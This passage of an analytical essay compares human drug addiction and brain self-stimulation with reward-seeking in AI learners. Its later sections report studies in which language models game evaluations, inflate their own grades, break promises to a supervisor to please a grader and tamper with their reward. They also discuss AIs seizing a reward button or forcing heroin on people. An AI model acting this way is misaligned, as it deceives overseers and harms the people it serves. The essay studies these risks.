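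Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave several patients control of their own electrodes. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described a man with epilepsy who could choose between buttons. The man most often pressed one that made him feel he was about to recall a memory. This frustrated him, and he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus, even though that button did not give him the most pleasure. In 1972, another of Heath's patients pressed more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath was using the stimulation to try to change the man's sexual orientation, so the circumstances were far from those of a free choice.

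The clearest case of capture is a woman whom Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986). Her electrode, implanted for chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. She came to use it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she asked her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

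Matthis Synofzik and colleagues reported a very different case in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012). Their patient, a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. The doctors raised the voltage in steps while he described his feelings. He became happier and less anxious as it rose, but at five volts he found the happiness overwhelming and wanted less of it. They settled on a lower setting. Before he went home, he asked them to turn the voltage up a little so that he would feel somewhat happier in the following weeks, but they refused.

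He had felt the highest setting and still did not ask for it, though he did want a higher setting than the doctors thought right. This is some evidence against the idea that a single press is enough to hook a person, and it is what the weak drive for reward that Byrnes describes would look like. But if five volts felt overwhelming, it may not have felt best, and a hedonist could say that he picked the voltage he expected to enjoy most. He also had only minutes at the top setting and never held the control himself, whereas the woman had hers at home for a long time.

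We can't estimate from these patients how many people would press such a button. Doctors chose where to place the electrodes for medical reasons, and journals are more likely to publish a report on a patient who presses all day than on one who loses interest.

### Heroin users and returning soldiers

There is far better evidence on how many heroin users become dependent. James Anthony and colleagues estimated in 1994, from a national survey of Americans, that 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent on it at some point. That figure is probably too low, because household surveys tend to miss people who are homeless, in prison or dead. Thirty years later, Robinson and Berridge cited a somewhat higher range of 25–40%, but even at 40%, most users do not become dependent.

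People who try heroin are not a random sample. They may be more drawn to drugs than others, in which case the average person's risk would be lower than theirs, or they may have tried heroin because they already knew how to limit their use. Many also stop after a few doses. In the toy model, a learner with a low learning rate preferred the drug only after five forced doses, so someone who stops after two has hardly tested the prediction.

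The American soldiers who served in Vietnam provide a better test, because many had become addicted. Heroin there was cheap, pure and easy to get. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led a study of men who returned in September 1971, which she revisited in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993). Her team interviewed about 900 men within roughly a year of their return and followed up many two years later. About a third of the soldiers had tried heroin in Vietnam, and about a fifth had been addicted to opiates.

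Of the men who had been addicted, only 5% became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and 12% at any time within three years. About half used heroin again at some point after their return, so the 12% who became addicted again were about a quarter of those who went back to the drug. That is no higher than the usual estimates for people trying heroin for the first time, although these men had already learned how rewarding it was.

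The simplest version of the toy learner can't explain this. Its estimate for the drug would stay high until experience lowered it, so it would have returned to heroin as soon as it got home. To reproduce what the soldiers did, the learner needs separate estimates for separate situations. A man might have learned that heroin was the best thing available on a base in Vietnam, but almost nothing about using it in Ohio, where he had a job and a family and the drug was expensive and illegal. Turner's context-dependent shards would work like this.

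A reward maximiser might also have quit heroin after returning from Vietnam. Heroin at home was weaker and riskier, and civilian life was more pleasant than the war, so the most rewarding choice could well have changed. The soldiers were not randomly assigned to go home or stay, either. The army tested men's urine before departure and held back those who tested positive, which gave users a strong reason to stop and a few days' practice at stopping. Robins's results are good evidence that heavy exposure to heroin need not permanently fix a person's preferences, but they don't show whether those preferences were for reward.

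### Would a stronger drug capture everyone?

Someone who expects the button to win could reply that all these drugs are weak versions of it that also have drawbacks. The experiments give this reply a lot of support. Only a minority of mice preferred the laser reward when it was 2 bursts of light, but a large majority did when it was 30, and raising the dose did much the same for cocaine. Free access to heroin ended rats' near-unanimous preference for company. We therefore shouldn't use the 90% who opened the door, or the 85% who preferred saccharin to cocaine, to predict what animals would do with a much stronger reward. The soldiers' recovery is also weak evidence, because going home changed both the drug and its price.

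The six mice that kept choosing fat over the strong stimulation are harder to dismiss. The laser acts directly on dopamine cells, works at once and has no known hangover. Mice have heard no warnings about addiction, so they can't be avoiding the laser out of fear of later harm. But the strong stimulation lasted only about 15 seconds, and in the shock experiment all 27 mice preferred it to fat before the shocks began. If the stimulation were longer or more intense, every mouse might choose it over fat.

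The finding that the same burst of dopamine leaves different mice with different preferences also holds, at least at the strengths researchers have tried. So does the finding that a drawback can change what they choose. Two-thirds of the mice that preferred the laser switched to a drop of fat when the laser carried a risk of a mild shock. A clean super-heroin would by definition have no such drawback, but any real device that took away a person's friends or work would.

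On balance, the evidence favours the commenter's prediction that people who used a strong enough device would behave as if they wanted it, but gives much less support to the idea that they would want little else. Even animals that have taken a lot of a drug usually respond to a good alternative. *Supply of a nondrug substitute reduces escalated heroin consumption* (2007) reports this for rats whose heroin use had already escalated.

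### Growing up with the drug

No experiment closely resembles the commenter's last case, people who grew up on super-heroin, and raising a child that way would be unethical. The soldiers had about twenty years of ordinary life before they tried heroin, and the patients with electrodes had longer. When they turned away from the reward, they had families, jobs and habits to return to.

A person raised on super-heroin would have none of these, or would have learned to value them very little. A learner that spent every day on the drug would never have had the toy learner's experience of work and friends. The usual laboratory cage, with a drug lever and nothing else to do, only slightly resembles such an upbringing. Researchers could come closer by giving young animals the laser before they had much chance to play or explore, then offering them food and company as adults. If the animals slowly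 came to prefer company, the drug's hold would have depended on their not knowing anything else, and if they never did, the commenter would be right, at least about rats.

Even that result might not count as addiction. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that the brain rewards addictive choices in the same way as any others, and that they differ only in the time course of their rewards. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) says that a reward has hijacked someone if the preference it produces is only temporary. A person who craves heroin at night and regrets it each morning fits that description. If the preference never wavered, it would be indistinguishable from a normal goal, except that it would eventually reduce evolutionary fitness. By this standard, the soldiers who lost interest in heroin at home had been hijacked in Vietnam, but a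 person raised on super-heroin who wanted it steadily all their life would just have an unusual goal.

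## Whether a more capable learner would come to seek reward

The mice that pressed a lever for laser light knew nothing about dopamine. People can learn how heroin works and still refuse it, but they also plan badly and often misjudge how they will feel. A more capable learner might realise that food and friends had only ever been ways of getting reward, and start seeking reward directly. If so, people's refusal of heroin would be better evidence of the limits of human intelligence than of what reward does to a learner.

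### The button and the wire

Byrnes debated this in 2025 with cousin_it, the commenter who had asked him about the mathematician's drug. The exchange is in the comments on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's criticism of a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton for AI agents that would learn mainly from their own experience.

Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a big red button on a wall. He expects it to want the button pressed, and to take control of the button if it can. A wire behind the wall carries the signal from the button to the agent. The agent could open the wall, short the wire and get the reward without a press, but Byrnes thinks it wouldn't necessarily want to. On his account of credit assignment, learners come to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward.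 If the agent did short the wire once, its value estimates would change and it would want to short the wire again.

Cousin_it thought this was too delicate to last. An unintelligent agent would be content with videos of someone pressing the button, and a more intelligent one would care about the real button. A slightly more intelligent agent would notice the wire behind it and "turn its gaze slightly closer to the reward itself". Cousin_it also asked whether it would matter if the agent had known during training that buttons usually have wires behind them.

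Byrnes replied that he had assumed the agent did know. He said it might even keep a drawer of similar buttons and wire them up for its own projects. He compared the agent to himself, saying that he likes to think he is pretty smart and doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

So the two agree about cocaine but draw different conclusions from it. Byrnes is confident that the brain learns by reinforcement, and concludes that such learning need not make anyone want cocaine. Cousin_it, who is confident that an agent shaped only by its own rewards would be drawn to wireheading, concludes that something else must have shaped people. The main candidate is evolution. In a world where any mistake is fatal, a creature could not learn caution from its own rewards and would have to inherit it. Cousin_it thinks that people mostly carry out strategies that evolution and culture worked out, and that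 their own learning adds only a little.

Evolution explains a fear of cliffs better than a refusal of cocaine. Our ancestors fell off cliffs, but they had no purified drugs or electrodes, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific aversion to triggering their own reward signals. Cousin_it's explanation therefore works only if evolution gave people a more general concern for what really happens. Evolution may have done this by influencing which ideas get credit for a reward, as Byrnes suggests, in which case his position and cousin_it's are fairly close.

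Byrnes also answered the point about the videos. His agent never stops learning, so it loses interest when it watches a video and no reward follows. Similarly, someone with depression might put on jazz they used to love, feel nothing, and not bother again. But continued learning would only stop an agent from watching videos, which bring no reward, and not from shorting the wire, which does. Byrnes accepts that wireheading is an attractor, a state that learners tend to stay in once they reach it.

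He thinks the agent is protected because it judges the plan by its old values, before the new reward can change them. By those values, opening the wall would wreck the best thing in the world and make the agent stop caring about it. He denies that this is a false belief that greater intelligence would correct. The agent can understand the wire perfectly and still not want to short it, just as studying a drug's chemistry does not make a person addicted to it.

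### Wanting the button pressed

Byrnes also considers a plan he calls "reward button alignment", in which developers use such a button on purpose. They would connect an AI's reward function to a physical button, press it a few times, and then promise more presses in return for work, such as writing an app or earning a billion dollars. A few presses should be enough to make the AI want more, since people need only one delicious meal at a restaurant to start planning their next visit. Byrnes calls the plan terrible, because a sufficiently capable AI would try to seize the button and stop anyone from interfering with it.

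This AI would be dangerous, but it would not be wireheading. Byrnes points out that wanting someone to press the button is different from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry is. The press is an event in the world, and the learning process credits each reward to it. He thinks the AI probably wouldn't also want reward for its own sake, though he doesn't rule it out.

One reader objected that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them, or want a better drug, so the AI's desires might not settle on the button. Byrnes replied that people want to stop wanting drugs because of their other drives, and the developers would have switched off such drives in the AI. He added that the AI might try other red buttons in search of a better one, but would find them disappointing.

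For someone addicted to heroin, the syringe is like a visible button that delivers reward. If Byrnes is right, even people who grew up on super-heroin would want the drug, not the neural signal that made them want it. They would behave like reward maximisers only until someone offered them an unfamiliar device that produced more of the signal without any heroin. On Byrnes's account, they could refuse the device for the same reason other people refuse heroin.

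### How good would the shortcut have to be?

Byrnes's answer to cousin_it depends on how much weight the idea of reward has in the agent's choices. In the candy example, the idea of the reward signal came second and got a value of 0.0625, compared with 0.9375 for candy.

Suppose the agent learned about its button in the same order, and that it multiplies the second number by the amount of reward it expects. A press that brings a reward of 1 is then worth 0.9375 + 0.0625 = 1. Shorting the wire involves no press, so it is worth only 0.0625 times the reward it would bring. The agent will leave the wire alone if shorting it would bring less than 16 times the usual reward. If shorting it would bring 100 times the usual reward, it is worth 6.25, and the agent opens the wall even though it has never tried this before.

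In this model, a more capable agent with the same desires can find or build larger sources of reward, so even a weak drive for reward can be enough to make it seek them. Byrnes could fairly object that desire may not grow in proportion to the reward on offer, and that the agent would also take into account the loss of its button. If it valued that loss at 10, the wire would have to bring more than 176 times the usual reward.

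The order of learning also matters a great deal. If the agent had both ideas in mind from the first press, each would end up valued at 0.5, and the agent would choose the wire once it offered more than twice the usual reward. So Cousin_it was right to ask what the agent already knew during training.

### Protecting present goals

Turner expects more intelligent agents to be less likely to wirehead, because almost any goal would give them the same reason to avoid it as his rubbish-collecting robot had. His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that such a robot might still seize the button, but only to stop people from using it to change the robot's values.

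People sometimes protect their goals in this way. *Reward Function Design* gives examples of alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Byrnes describes these people as editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

But this argument applies equally to whichever goal the agent has first. An intelligent person raised on super-heroin would have just as good a reason to protect their desire for the drug, and might refuse treatment because it would make them care about friends instead. Turner recommends keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from babies.

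An agent may also be unable to protect its goals from training it can't avoid. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small OpenAI language model, gpt-oss-20b, a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The same reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate of the original model, which hadn't been taught the rules, from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible tasks. The models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat.

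In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Halfway through training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models with rules to 60%, but by the end there was little difference. The models with rules first reasoned that their rules didn't apply in 92% of those harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

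The models were like a person whom others repeatedly expose to a drug, so their failure doesn't show that an agent free to choose would give up its goals. Turner's argument also requires the agent to foresee that training would change it, and these small models may not have done so. Still, the rules at best slowed the change, even though the models had learned them thoroughly and could apply them.

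### Agents that plan

Turner limited his 2022 argument to learners without a model of the world. Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks this leaves out the cases that matter. People plan their most important decisions, and he expects any highly capable AI to do the same. He thinks people aim at reward but are bad at it. They judge an option by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how good each one feels. Someone offered the experience machine pictures their abandoned family, and that image outweighs all the pleasure. More rational people would weigh the outcomes more accurately, so Herd expects more capable agents to pursue reward more strictly.

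Suppose the person imagines two pleasant scenes inside the machine, worth 8 and 6, and one of their family grieving, worth −20. The average is −2, so they refuse. Herd would call this a mistake, because the person will feel none of that grief once inside. But it is a mistake only if the person's own future feelings are all they care about. If they also care about their family, −20 may accurately measure how bad that outcome is, and better forecasting wouldn't change it.

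Another participant in the same discussion doubted that intelligence has much effect on whether a learner seeks reward, since many very capable people sacrifice reward for things they care about. A serious hedonist must also give up present pleasure for a distant future self, and anyone who can do that can evidently work for something other than how they feel now.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argues that even a simple learning rule without a model of the world can produce an agent that has one. Suppose one lever gives a reward 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds occasionally swap. A network that has only learned "pull the left lever" will keep pulling it after a swap until further training changes the habit. But if the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, training can teach it to detect swaps.

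Suppose such a network starts with a 1% suspicion that the levers have swapped. Each failure to pay is four times as likely from the worse lever as from the better one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After three failures in a row the odds are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. After four they are 256 to 99, or 72%, and the network should change levers, which it can do without further training.

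The network clearly uses information about reward to get more of it, so Gwern is right that a simple training rule can produce something more sophisticated than a habit. But during training, a record of reward always meant that a lever had paid out. We can't tell whether the network seeks the payouts or the record until someone tests it with one but not the other.

The same difficulty affects Gwern's dispute with Turner over AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good each resulting position is. Gwern points out that with enough searching, the network's errors stop affecting the choice, and the program will pick whichever move leads to the most reward. Programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain, since they get no extra reward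 for winning by more. Turner replies that in practice the choice of move depends mostly on the network, which may have learned to favour something correlated with reward, such as winning itself. AlphaZero models only the board, so its search could never include a plan to tamper with the score.

Whether better planning leads an agent to seek reward depends on how the agent scores the futures it imagines. If it scores them by predicted reward, as Herd and Gwern expect, better planning will lead it to wirehead, but if it scores them by values it has already learned, better planning will help it get the things it values. Byrnes made this point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, where he adopts the slogan "Utility ≠ Reward". Greater intelligence improves an agent's forecasts in either case, but it doesn't obviously change which scoring rule the agent uses.

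### Gaming a test and wanting a reward

Researchers can test some of this in AI systems, because they can choose what gets rewarded and compare learners of different abilities. But much of what people call "reward hacking" is not evidence that a system wants reward. In a later essay (2025), Turner separates two things that the term covers. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that passes the known tests but doesn't solve the problem. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. A student who crams for an exam without understanding the subject is doing something like specification gaming, and need not care about marks as such.

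Turner thought that nearly everything observed by then was specification gaming. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, researchers led a language model through a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. The model then altered its own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Turner has withdrawn one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that a learner would acquire other values before it had the idea of reward, as children grow attached to friends long before they hear about dopamine. But developers train language models on an enormous amount of text before any reinforcement learning begins, and that text includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that seek it. A model's reasoning may therefore already involve reward when its first rewards arrive, and those rewards can reinforce that reasoning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely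 than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a true reward optimiser.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, each model controlled its reward directly by grading its own answer and receiving that grade as its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a third, it gave no grade and the reward was again external. Training lasted 500 rounds.

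When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward was only external. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on it, so control over the reward accounted for only about 0.37 of the inflation. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

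From the first round, these models could raise their own reward by giving a high grade. This was an ordinary action that they were already inclined to take, and reward reinforced it. The policy-gradient rule predicts this for any learner, even one with no concept of reward. The experiment therefore confirms that learners keep taking the shortcut once they have tried it, which Byrnes and cousin_it both accept. It doesn't test whether a learner that merely understood the shortcut would want to take it.

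### Changing what a model believes about reward

An experiment by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, comes much closer to testing this. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about reward without rewarding them for acting on it. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained some copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, stating that the automated grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained other copies on documents stating the opposite.

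Each model then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
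| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing what the late version of o3 believed was enough to change what it did. This poses a problem for Turner and Byrnes's explanation of the heroin refusal, which requires that someone can believe a drug would be very rewarding and still not want it. The model behaved more like a person who starts wanting heroin after reading a convincing article about it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

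Højmark and colleagues used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to test whether the late version simply paid more attention to the documents. Over the course of training, models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the models' behaviour changed much less.

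The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' particular tricks. So training a model to game tests can also make it care more about the grader, even though these are different things.

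Models also reason about graders without any planted beliefs. The two o3 versions did so explicitly in 30–32% of runs on tests designed to bring this out. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's finding that suppressing a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5 lowered the model's reward in training, which shows that the representation affects its behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a large group of misbehaving OpenAI agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how they were scored.

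None of this shows that a model wants the reward signal itself. A grader's approval is more like someone pressing the button than like current in the wire, so the results fit Byrnes's account of an AI that wants its button pressed. In the promise experiment, finishing the task also pleased the grader, so the model never had to choose between the two. The models may also have wanted approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to their goals. Højmark and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

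Asking models whether they seek reward doesn't help much. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to almost any question about reward by reasoning at length about what the questioner wants it to think, and its reasoning supports nearly any interpretation. Even a plain statement such as "I should do this to get a higher reward" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a phrase the model picked up from its training data.

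### Why more training might make it worse

If sensitivity to the grader does grow during training, task variety may be one reason. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can make thoughts about reward dominate even if they are rare at the start. A commenter on *Physics of RL* adds that a model that reasons explicitly about reward might improve faster, because it can apply what it learns in one task to the next.

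The blocking rule gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose that a learner rotates through several tasks, such as tidying rooms, solving mazes and writing sonnets, and thinks about both the task and reward each time. Every task strengthens the idea of reward, but only tidying strengthens the idea of a tidy room. With n tasks, each worth a reward of 1, the idea of reward ends up with a value of n/(n + 1), and the idea of each task with a value of 1/(n + 1).

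| Kinds of task | Value of each task | Value of the idea of reward | Reward at which a shortcut wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | More than 1.33 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | More than 1.11 |

A language model that trains on thousands of different tasks and already knows what a grader is looks a lot like the bottom row. People are less like that row because they learn about reward signals so late.

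### What would settle it

Turner has said what would prove him wrong about AI systems. After ordinary training, a system would have to choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in many different settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, not just find an unintended solution. For a stricter version of the prediction, researchers would have to show that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from stories about AI in the training data, for instance by training a model on data without such stories.

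That result would show that training can produce a reward maximiser, but not that intelligence does. The late version of o3 was more capable than the early one, but it had also received far more reward, and either difference could explain why it was more focused on the grader. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary an agent's planning ability while keeping its reward history the same.

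Researchers could do this with Byrnes's button by training agents from scratch in a simulated world, with no human text and no evolved instincts, and rewarding them whenever someone pressed the button. The agents would learn how wires work from other devices but would never get a reward from a wire. The researchers would then give some agents much more time to plan, tell them truthfully how large a reward the wire would bring, and record whether they opened the wall. Only the first attempt would count, because everyone expects an agent that has shorted the wire once to do it again.

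If only the better planners chose the wire, cousin_it would be right that learners trained by reward increasingly aim at it as they become more intelligent. Byrnes would be right if even the best planners understood the wire but still chose the button, and explaining why people refuse cocaine would not require a special evolved trait.

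## What to count as a person's preferences

The last step of the heroin comment bears on whether an adviser, human or machine, should connect someone to the heroin button. The commenter calls the refusal of heroin a "fully valid" preference, although it doesn't maximise the signal that produced it. The commenter concludes that learning people's preferences requires studying their behaviour, and that measuring valence instead leaves much the same philosophical problems.

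It seems right that a preference can count even if the process that produced it tended towards something else. Evolution favoured parents whose children survived to have children of their own, but that is no reason to discount a parent's love for an adopted child. By the same reasoning, though, the craving of someone who has used the button for a year also counts, because the same learning process produced it from the same signal. So if an adviser should respect the refusal and resist the craving, the reason can't be their origin, and the comment offers no other test.

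### Looking inside the brain

Worley hoped the commenter was partly wrong. He accepted that a brain scan is still an observation of behaviour, that of neurons. But people who see only outward actions have to make large assumptions about what counts as wanting something. Worley thought a detailed and correct model of the brain would let them make smaller assumptions, and so fewer mistakes.

The experiment in which mice chose between fat and laser light gives him some support, because a researcher could have made a fair guess at each mouse's choice from its dopamine responses to the cues.

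An example in Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also supports Worley. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win, given her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she will probably lose, given his confidence. The call is consistent with both explanations, but if we could read the procedure in her head and saw that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money.

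This works only if we know that the quantity we have labelled "chance of winning" is in fact the chance of winning. Brain activity isn't labelled, and neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals. Worley is probably right that brain data would reduce the assumptions we need, but even an adviser with a perfect scanner would have to assume which counts, the valence of imagining the button or the valence of being on the drug, and the two could lead to opposite advice.

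### An AI that creates a craving

A person's behaviour doesn't settle what they prefer either. In Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model* (2016), an AI trying to satisfy a person's preferences can only force heroin on them or leave them alone. The person can then seek heroin or avoid it, strongly or mildly, or be indifferent. They will desperately seek more if the AI forced the drug on them, and mildly avoid it if it didn't.

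The AI scores an action 2 if it satisfies a strong preference and 1 if it satisfies a mild one, and the score is negative if the action goes against the preference. At first, the AI assigns a 0.45 probability that the person strongly prefers to avoid heroin and a 0.45 probability that they mildly prefer to avoid it. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to a strong preference for heroin, forcing the drug on the person would have an expected score of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15.

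Then the AI learns how people really behave. It assumes that people are rational, so only one preference fits that behaviour. It concludes that the person strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise.

| | Force heroin | Leave the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI learns how people behave | At most −1.15 | At least 1.15 |
| After | 2 | 1 |

So the AI forces heroin on the person. This is not manipulation by the AI's own criteria, because it treats the two-part preference as a fixed fact about the person and picks the part it can satisfy best.

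Armstrong attributes the problem to the AI's wrong assumption about how preferences lead to actions. If it assumed that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, whatever they wanted before, it would learn nothing from the craving, just as the evidentialist learned nothing from a corrupted reward signal. But the AI can't discover this by observing people, because any behaviour is compatible with rationality if the preferences are complicated enough. In this model, learning to predict people better makes the AI treat them worse. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns more generally that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them.

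A commenter on *Heroin model* found a gap in the argument. Suppose we subtract 1,000 from the reward for every outcome in which the AI forces heroin on the person. Once on heroin, the person still prefers more of it to less and behaves as before, but forcing the drug is now worth −998, so the AI doesn't do it. The person's behaviour with and without forced heroin therefore doesn't show how the two situations compare in value. Armstrong replied that he had meant the intensity of the drug-seeking to indicate the size of the reward. The commenter asked why it couldn't equally indicate how bad it was to go without the drug. This is a fair question, since heroin withdrawal is severe.

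The commenter also suggested watching whether people try to bring the event about or prevent it. Someone who fights off the needle shows that they rank life on heroin below life without it. The person in Armstrong's model never gets the chance to resist, but someone who refuses to press the heroin button shows the same ranking. The refusal is therefore more informative than the craving, though it still only shows how a person who hasn't tried the drug ranks the two lives.

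Another commenter on *Heroin model* replaced the heroin with a sock. If an AI gives someone a single sock and they go looking for another, the mathematics is the same as in the heroin case, but nobody would call it manipulation. So the AI needs information from outside the model to distinguish the two cases.

### Preference or mistake

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved a general version of this result. They divide a person into a reward function R, which here means a list of how much the person wants each outcome and has nothing to do with brain signals, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, a pair fits the person when

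p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any wants whatsoever, some planner makes them fit. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the wants and simply outputs the behaviour. At least three explanations therefore fit someone who refuses the button:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid heroin | Picks the best option |
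| To have heroin | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Refuses heroin automatically |

Watching the person in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right, since each can fit the person's behaviour in all of them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it takes very little code to reverse both the wants and the planner. The third needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

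They also argue that a sensible account of a real person is more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it must include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the reversed explanation is a serious problem by itself, because an adviser who believed it would force heroin on everyone who refused it.

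No sensible adviser would believe it. People infer one another's wishes fairly well because they share assumptions, such as that others usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough. They let an adviser reasonably take a refusal at face value. The commenter who told us to study behaviour needs them too, and acknowledged this by saying that the philosophical problems would remain.

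The assumptions can also give an adviser too much power. If an AI is confident that it knows what someone wants and that the person is bad at getting it, taking over their decisions can improve its results by its own measure. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their model cannot yet represent a person's right to run their own life. An adviser who classed the refusal of clean super-heroin as a bias might then think that pressing the button was kind.

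### What a refusal is for

Even a perfectly rational choice can mislead an adviser about what someone wants for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

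Refusing heroin is ambiguous in the same way. A man who refuses it to protect his job and his friendships may be glad of morphine after an operation. An adviser that had recorded "avoids opioids" as one of his ultimate goals would leave him in pain.

Even a slight confusion of this kind can do a lot of damage. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that moves through three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M, after which it starts again. On each step in the ordinary state, it has only a small chance ε of leaving. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step.

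The stepping stone is unpleasant, but its *value*, in the sense of the temporal-difference rule, is about 97 points higher than that of the ordinary state, because the goal is one step away. Suppose the agent learns a reward function that mixes the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of confusion. If β is 0.05 and we set the ordinary state's value to 0, the learned reward for the stepping stone is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9. The agent can get this reward on every step by staying on the stepping stone, while a full round gives an average learned reward of only about 1.0 a step. So it stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 a step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 is enough to cause this.

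The example is deliberately sensitive, because the agent can rarely reach the goal but can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues think many real situations have both features. They cite an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback and stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting its patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never moves on to a cure. An AI addiction counsellor could fail similarly if it kept arranging small temptations for a client to refuse.

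The confusion is easy to make because people choose partly by what they expect to happen later, while common methods of learning from their choices assume that they consider only immediate reward. If people compare single steps, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

Someone who relied on measuring valence could make the opposite mistake. An adviser who traced a friendship back to the reward signal that first made it attractive might offer the person that signal directly, as though the friends were still only a means to it. But how someone came to want something doesn't show whether they now want it as a means or an end. The adviser would do better to ask what the person would still want if heroin no longer threatened their job or their friends.

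### Two readings of an addict

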